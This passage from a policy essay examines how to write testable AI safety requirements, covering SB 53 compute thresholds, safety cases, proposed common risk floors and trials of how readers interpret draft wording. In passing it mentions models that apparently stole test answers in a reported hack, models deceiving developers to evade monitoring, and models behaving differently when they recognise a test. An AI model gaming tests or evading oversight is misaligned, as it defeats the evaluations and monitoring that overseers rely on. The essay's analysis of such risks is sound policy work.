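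The best protection against outdated numbers is to give each one an expiry date and name a person who has to renew or replace it. The company should be able to tighten a number immediately but need outside approval to relax it. Vague terms also become outdated, but less visibly, because someone reading the policy can't tell whether the company's staff still interpret "reasonable security" as they did in 2023.

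The most serious objection is that a measurable substitute can replace the real aim. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training where it practises tasks such as writing code. According to oaoage, three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be riskier.

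The same thing could happen with the sample clause if it measured only failures. A system that refused every question about biology would pass all 299 trials and be useless to a hospital, so the clause also limits refusals of legitimate requests. But a second measure can't cover everything the company cares about. The company should therefore state the aim above the numbers and require the responsible person to reject any model that misses the numbers. She should also be free to reject one that meets them but still looks dangerous. This brings back some judgement, but she can use it only to be more cautious.

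### Compute thresholds as a test case

Some laws define which AI models they cover by the amount of computation used in training. The threshold is an exact number, and a developer can estimate a model's training computation before anyone tests the model. Under SB 53, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had used less computation, including some that advanced the frontier. Whether the law still applied to Anthropic depends on how it counts computation and whom it covers.

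SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anthropic's figures also include this later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The two methods therefore seem broadly comparable. SB 53's definition doesn't mention computation used for experiments or to generate training data, so two developers might count differently.

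The law covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the line. It puts heavier duties on "large" developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A commenter replying to backslashN's post points out that "most" doesn't rule out the largest Claude models being above 10²⁶. If even one is, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one, so it must publish a safety framework and follow it.

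But most of the duties apply only to models above the threshold. The developer's framework has to cover those models, and the developer has to publish a report when it releases one. It must also report serious incidents that involve them, while the law only encourages such reports for smaller models. Anthropic could therefore release a powerful model below the threshold without the report required for a weaker model above it. Kaplan's disclosure shows that the threshold no longer reliably identifies the most capable models, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has escaped SB 53.

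Changing the compute threshold might not fix every gap. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that relying on that threshold alone had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

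The law's definitions are another possible reason. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Models that stole the answers to a test may not have met any of these definitions, however much computation their training used. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

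Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. McCandlish said this might affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because it believes it trains models more efficiently. The technology investor David Sacks objected to a federal bill with the same threshold and said Anthropic had written the bill. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he argued that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. A revenue condition like California's would exempt most start-ups whatever the threshold, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

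The lower threshold would also soon be outdated. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's worked example, then after two years a developer would need only about a tenth of the computation to get the same result. A model that takes just over 10²⁶ operations to train today would then take about 10²⁵.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust one of its definitions by regulation. This would have made the law easier to keep up to date, but the legislature removed that power, along with a requirement for independent audits from 2030, to address opponents' concerns.

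Compute is still useful for deciding which developers have to test their models, because a regulator can apply it before any test exists, but it is a poor way to decide which models need safeguards. Kaplan proposes combining several measures for pacing AI development, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### Three ways to design a requirement

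The simplest design is a fixed number, such as a compute threshold. The main alternatives are a goal with a written argument that the developer has met it, and a fixed procedure with numbers that can be revised.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | Everyone can tell in advance what it requires | It can become irrelevant while remaining in force |
| Stated goal with a written argument | It can combine many kinds of evidence and fit a new kind of system | Two reviewers may disagree about whether the argument is good enough |
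| Fixed procedure with revisable numbers | Results stay comparable while the threshold keeps up | Whoever revises the numbers can quietly weaken them |

Engineers call the written argument a safety case. A developer might state the goal that its model won't make it much easier for a novice to produce a biological weapon, then break this down into smaller claims. One claim might be that novices do little better with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test of this in which novices simulate the main steps with and without access to a model. Another claim might be that the safeguards would block the help even if the model could give it, and the 299 trials would be evidence for that. A reviewer can then say exactly which claim she rejects.

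The risk is that the developer ends up judging its own argument. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a "compelling argument" about biological risk but did not name the tests that would settle it. Anthropic wrote in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, on a very literal reading, "many models already" gave the "significant help" described in its higher threshold. But it thought this reading missed the risks the policy was about, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may well have been right about the danger, but an outsider can't hold a company to a threshold if the company decides after testing not to apply the literal wording.

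A developer making a safety case should therefore say beforehand what evidence would defeat each claim. Someone outside the company should judge the argument, and if they reject it, the developer shouldn't release the model. The argument should also expire when its assumptions no longer hold. METR's agreement about Anthropic's models, for example, would expire if the models became much more capable.

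The third design puts the procedure in the requirement and the numbers in an annex. For the sample clause, the annex could contain the 1% limit, the number of trials and the 200 hours. The cycle that Buscemi and colleagues propose for the EU's AI Act would suit this design. An organisation turns a legal requirement into a test, runs it and reports the results, and regulators use what they learn to adapt their guidance or rules. Buscemi and colleagues want assessors to record both the verdict and any difficulties with testing, such as a threshold that was hard to set or the lack of a good test.

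This learning won't happen automatically. Allen (2025) reviewed ten years of financial "sandboxes", in which companies try out new products under a regulator's supervision, and found limited evidence that the benefits to those companies had improved the wider regulatory system. So a requirement with revisable numbers should also set a date for each revision and name the person responsible for it.

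### A proposal for common thresholds

Each company can follow good drafting rules and still choose different thresholds from its competitors. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a way to derive common minimums from the wording that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI already use. Their method, published in July, has four main steps:

1. Put the companies' thresholds side by side and find what they have in common.
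2. Translate them into a shared unit, such as expected harm or the speed of AI progress.
3. Choose a test that outsiders can repeat, and fix its settings.
4. Set a floor that applies to every company, and list the evidence an auditor would need. Companies may set stricter thresholds of their own.

For cyberattacks, the shared unit is expected harm per year. Anterola and colleagues multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm from each success. For example, they assume 80 million phishing attempts a year without AI, of which 10% succeed and cost $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. If a model raised the number of attempts by 10% and changed nothing else, it would add $8 billion. They then adjust for who can use the model. If limiting access to vetted customers reduced exposure to 2% of its level under public access, the added harm would fall to $160 million.

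The researchers chose most of these inputs themselves and describe them as illustrative. Their starting estimate for all cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The floor they propose depends on whether a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on the dollar figures. The test uses a fixed setup and a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes).

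Their example is persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 completed none of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed two, and Claude Mythos Preview completed six. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and added safeguards. Anthropic's policy had no cybersecurity threshold, so Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered no requirements under it. The common floor would have required extra safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

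The statistical rule needs more work. A model crosses the floor when the lower confidence bound on its completion rate is above zero. Anterola and colleagues want to prevent the result from depending on a single noisy attempt, but one success always puts the bound above zero. The result therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of crossing the floor in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. The proposal requires developers to fix the number of attempts beforehand but doesn't say what it should be, so a company that wanted to stay below the floor could choose a small number.

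In biology, the companies' lower thresholds are worded similarly, but the researchers found no test that was good enough for a floor. Some tests are too easy for current models, and others cover only part of the process or have not been repeated by outsiders. Anthropic's trials compared experts' work with and without a model. The improvement was 1.82-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97-fold for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so, as with two failures in 300 trials, nobody can tell whether the true improvement for Opus 4.5 was below 2.

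For automated AI research, Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds are closely related. Anthropic's is twice the normal rate of progress, sustained for a year, which produces 24 months of progress in 12. OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for "several months", which Anterola and colleagues take to mean three, so it produces 15 months of progress in three. Each amounts to 12 months more progress than usual. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to progress "substantially accelerating", which is compatible with either.

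The researchers set the floor at five times the normal rate of progress for at least three months and tested it on Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's capability index in April 2026, compared with 145 for Opus 4.5 about 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so the model did not reach the floor.

A floor based on the rate alone has a serious gap. A company could progress at four times the normal rate for a whole year without crossing it. That would add 36 extra months of progress, three times as much as either company's threshold describes. Measuring the extra progress itself would close the gap. The floor could be 12 extra months within any one year, whether gained in a short burst or steadily.

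A regulator would also need new powers to enforce a common minimum standard. Anterola and colleagues point out that California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a standard it never adopted.

### Matching the design to the risk

The three areas differ mainly in how well anyone can measure them, and the choice of design should follow from that.

| Subject | Suitable design | Reason |
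|---|---|---|
| Reporting times, record-keeping and who has to run tests | Fixed numbers | They are easy to count, and a slightly wrong number does limited harm |
| Cyberattacks | Fixed procedure with revisable numbers | Outsiders can repeat the tests, but models and defences change quickly |
| Biological weapons | Safety case, with numerical tests of the safeguards | No single test covers the whole danger, but testers can count how often safeguards fail |
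| Automated AI research | Fixed procedure for measuring progress, with a written argument about its cause | Benchmarks can show that progress is faster, but not why |
| Misalignment | Safety case that outsiders judge | A model may behave differently when it recognises a test |

Misalignment is the hardest risk to write a testable requirement for. A run of 299 trials without a failure is weak evidence of safety if the model could tell it was being tested. The safety case should therefore also include evidence that doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, such as which computers it can reach, what it can do without a person's approval and how quickly staff can shut it down. Testers can check each of these directly, and a company can write each as a requirement with all ten parts.

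## Trying out the wording before it binds anyone

People can read a requirement differently even when a company has filled in all ten parts. The car safety specialists disagreed even though their rules were exact. A company can check for this by having people apply the draft to the same cases and comparing their verdicts. This is more informative than asking reviewers to mark unclear passages. The students who did that with American health record rules marked very different passages, so it isn't a reliable check.

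### How to run a trial

1. Collect cases. Someone other than the drafter gathers descriptions of real systems, including clear cases on both sides and borderline ones.
2. Hand out the draft. Several teams get the draft and the cases. They work separately and can't ask the drafter what she meant.
3. Record the answers. For each case, every team writes down whether the requirement applies, what it would measure, its verdict and the words it relied on.
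4. Compute agreement. The company does this separately for scope, measure and verdict, and reports raw agreement next to kappa.
5. Interview the teams that disagree. The interviewer asks what they took the words to mean and which facts they assumed.
6. Revise and repeat, with new teams and some new cases.

A drafter who tested a policy only on easy cases could make almost any text look clear. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, score a policy by how much people disagree about what it permits in a set of cases, and warn that the score is meaningful only for those cases and readers. To get hard cases, they gave a language model two rival policies and asked for situations that complied with one and broke the other. A company could do the same with two readings of its draft.

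Teams shouldn't compare notes before they answer. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three Thai bar examiners grade the same answers for *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*. The researchers held no calibration session beforehand because it would have erased the differences in interpretation they wanted to measure.

The interviews are needed because a split can come from missing facts as well as from the wording. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Chen and Zhang treated these causes separately, giving more context to people who were unsure and having people with different perspectives discuss the case. This reduced both problems, while a single remedy tended to reduce one at the expense of the other.

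The teams should include people who will have to use the text, such as engineers, lawyers and auditors. At least one team, such as product managers with a launch date to meet, should have a reason to read it narrowly. A critic of the company could look for the strictest reading. OpenAI might have discovered the dispute over its cybersecurity clause this way before a release depended on it.

Five teams are enough to find a common disagreement but may miss a rarer one. If one practitioner in five reads a clause differently from the rest, there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that none of five randomly chosen teams will read it that way. It takes 14 teams to bring that chance below 5%. A small trial also gives only a rough estimate of agreement. With five teams and ten cases, a single case that splits them three to two lowers average pairwise agreement by six percentage points.

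Dong and colleagues tested how many readers and cases their method needed. They had a language model play 30 readers, who applied 20 university speech policies to 20 cases. Using only ten readers and ten cases produced nearly the same ranking of the policies as the full set (a correlation of 0.87), and using about eight readers and 15 cases raised the correlation above 0.9. These sample sizes are closer to a minimum, because ranking policies is easier than measuring one precisely and simulated readers may differ less than people do. A company could test early drafts with five teams and ten cases, then test the final text with about 15 teams and 20 cases before adopting it.

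### An invented example

Suppose a company drafts this clause: "A model that can independently complete the simulated network attack needs enhanced safeguards before release." It gives the clause and ten model descriptions to two teams of engineers and one team each of lawyers, auditors and product managers. (The company, the models and the results are all invented.)

All five teams agree that the clause covers every model and that they should look at whether the model completed the attack, but their verdicts differ. The last two columns show how many teams would require safeguards.

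| Model | Description | First draft | Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Completed the attack while nobody intervened | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 4–6 | Failed even when a person gave hints | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 7 | Completed it after an engineer restarted crashed software | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 | Completed it while a person approved each command | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 9 | Completed it after a person told it which server to try | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
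| 10 | Completed it "with minimal supervision" | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Five teams make ten pairs. On model 7, three teams said yes and two said no, so four of the ten pairs agree (three among the yes teams and one among the no teams). Across all ten models, an average of 78% of pairs agree, and kappa is 0.56. That average is inflated by six models that were easy. On the other four, only 45% of pairs agree.

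The interviews show that the word "independently" caused most of the trouble. One team of engineers took it to mean "mostly on its own" and would require safeguards for all four disputed models. The lawyers and the other engineers took it to mean "without being told what to do", but disagreed about whether approving a command counts as telling the model what to do. The auditors and product managers thought it meant that nobody intervened. This reading suits the product managers, but the auditors read it the same way, so self-interest isn't the only explanation.

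Model 10 has a different problem. Its description omits what the supervisor did, so each team guessed. The company needs to correct the description rather than the clause.

The redraft, which replaces the word "independently", reads: "A model needs enhanced safeguards before release if it can complete the simulated network attack without receiving any information or instructions from a person after the attempt begins." Five new teams apply it to the same ten descriptions, except that the description of model 10 now says a person watched and never intervened. Agreement rises to 96% and kappa to 0.92. Only one team dissents, on model 8, because it thinks a person who can reject commands is giving the model information. The company could settle this by adding a sentence about approvals. It should then test the clause on new cases, because it wrote the redraft with these ten in mind.

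### Evidence from labelling texts

Social scientists use a similar procedure to classify speeches or news articles. They write a codebook that defines each category, have several people apply it to a sample, and revise it where the labels differ. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested how much a revision can help. Three people used a codebook based on a published article to label whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was only about 0.27 on a scale that corrects for chance. Agreement rose to 0.64 after the researchers wrote clearer definitions, stated what to include and exclude, and added guidance on mixed cases.

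Some of that improvement may have come from practice. The three people were the researchers themselves, who had already labelled the same 100 texts and written the new codebook. But most of the recent language models they tested also matched the human labels more closely with the revised codebook, and the models carried nothing over from an earlier round. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Readers in a hurry might similarly struggle to follow a requirement that gets longer with every revision.

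Nakamura and colleagues recommend revising until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. After that, someone with authority has to decide the remaining cases.

### Sandboxes as tests of wording

Evidence from regulators is much thinner. Every EU country must set up at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned, and one official aim is to learn about the rules. Buscemi and colleagues describe an early pilot with Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies assess data protection risks. Legal experts from the sandbox project played the part of the national authority. The system wasn't high-risk, but Covenance volunteered to have it tested for robustness under Article 15.

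The testers had to decide what "robust" meant for this system. They took it to mean that the system should resist users who try to get around its checklist without answering fully, and found that it was initially vulnerable to this. They also had no data protection experts, so they had to assume what the correct answers were. The pilot helped Covenance, which added safeguards, but it was a weak test of the wording because only one group interpreted Article 15. Another group might have tested badly scanned documents or a new language instead.

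A separate pilot at a Luxembourg bank shows how much practitioners may have to add to a legal text. The team testing a customer service chatbot for bias started with seven demographic categories, such as country of origin, and had eleven after working with the bank's customer service staff.

Buscemi and colleagues don't claim that their approach improved the outcome of either pilot. A sandbox could provide better evidence about wording if the authority gave one system's documents to three assessors working separately, then compared the tests they chose before writing guidance. The law being tested would already be in force, so a legislature or standards body would learn more by running the same trial on a draft.

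### Language models as test readers

A language model can apply a draft to thousands of cases in less time than it takes to recruit 15 teams. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had five models judge whether chatbot replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

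They then tried to reduce disagreement over five of the rules. One model played 12 readers, each following a different approach to legal interpretation, such as reading words narrowly or reading them in light of their purpose. A second model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that produced the least disagreement. They measured disagreement with entropy, which is 0 when all readers give the same verdict and 1 when they split evenly between two verdicts. On 5,000 new conversations, entropy for "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.41 to 0.03 after the second model changed it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The other four rules also improved greatly. But all 12 readers were the same model, so they could all misread a rule in the same way.

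Telling readers how to interpret a rule can also help, without changing its text. When He and colleagues gave all five models the same interpretive approach, the models usually agreed more, though the best approach depended on the rule.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for unclear passages in OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values and collected answers from 12 models. Three models then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the specification. When the five models' answers differed widely, a majority of the judges found a problem with all five answers in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when the answers were alike.

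Agreement among the judges themselves reached a kappa of only 0.42. In one case, a chatbot gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. One judge approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, while another objected that leaving out well-established theories broke the rule on factual accuracy. A drafter who sees this disagreement knows to clarify whether an omission can make an answer inaccurate.

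There is decent evidence that models and people often find the same texts difficult. Nakamura and colleagues compared 13 models with three people on texts from 14 political science studies. On a scale from 0 to 0.5, disagreement among the models averaged about 0.08 when the people were unanimous and about 0.25 when they split. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) found that models were less certain about questions on which human annotators disagreed. Dong and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal that is unusually useful because it involved real disputes. In that study, a model scored the clarity of prediction-market contracts. If one contract in a pair was later disputed and the other wasn't, the scores would identify the disputed one about 75% of the time.

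However, disagreement among simulated readers only partly matches disagreement among people. Dong and colleagues had 30 American adults apply each of their 20 speech policies to 20 real campus controversies, and the correlation between the two kinds of disagreement was 0.48. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy was worked much worse. In another test, the researchers wrote some policies that sounded vague but were easy to apply and others that sounded concrete but depended on a contested term. The models' direct ratings put them in nearly the reverse of the correct order.

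Models can also give similar judgments when people disagree. In the Thai study, the grading rules didn't specify how to score a correct answer that left out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2. Of 26 models, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently reproduced the third examiner's reading. A company that had tested the rules only on models would have thought they were fairly clear.

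One likely reason is that models learn from much of the same text. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that researchers often choose the model that agrees best with a human panel, which favours the majority view. Models also don't face the launch deadlines that can lead engineers to look for a convenient reading.

Disagreement among models can also mislead, because it may come from how the tester phrased the question. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether 138 insurance claims were covered, phrasing each question in nine ways. Slight changes in wording could reverse a model's answer, and the models' judgements agreed only moderately, at best, with those of 1,338 people. Newer models may be more consistent, but a company that wanted its draft to look clear could still try several phrasings and report the most favourable result.

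Models are therefore better at finding cases for people to review than at replacing the reviewers. Nakamura and colleagues advise researchers to concentrate human review on texts where the models disagree. A company should also show people some cases where the models agree, or it will miss readings like the third examiner's. Similarly, the practitioners Lai and colleagues surveyed thought AI tools for checking requirements under the AI Act were promising but had strong concerns about full automation.

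### Clear but wrong

High agreement shows that a text is clear, but a clear text can still be wrong. In the invented example, all five teams end up agreeing that model 9 needs no extra safeguards, because a person told it which server to try. However, a criminal could give it the same hint. The redraft removed the disagreement by allowing only one reading, which may be the more dangerous one.

Something similar happened to one of the rules that He and colleagues revised. The original required a chatbot's response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version forbids responses that "promote or condone" them. Disagreement fell from 0.27 to 0.03, but the requirement changed too. A cake recipe satisfies the new rule but breaks a literal reading of the old one, because it does nothing to oppose torture. The new rule is probably more sensible, but it no longer requires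 the chatbot to object when a user defends torture. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match what the rule's author intended.

Drafters can also get agreement by forcing unclear cases into one category. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule such as "if in doubt, answer no" may make labels more consistent but less accurate. For a safety requirement, "if in doubt, add the safeguards" would usually be a better default, but it would be expensive if too many cases were doubtful.

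Dong and colleagues found little evidence in public debates that vague wording helps people agree. In four online discussions, proposals that their simulated readers found more ambiguous were not reliably more popular across opposing groups. In an experiment with small groups in Britain, more ambiguous statements got fewer "strongly agree" ratings and won over few opponents. Both results are only correlations, and negotiators may behave differently from the public. A committee might still object to testing a vague phrase that allowed its members to agree, but if it keeps the phrase, it should know which cases they disagree about.

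The company can check whether a redraft is right as well as clear by listing every case whose verdict changed and asking the person responsible for the requirement's aim whether each change is an improvement. In the invented example, she would have to explain why the team that wanted safeguards for model 9 was wrong.
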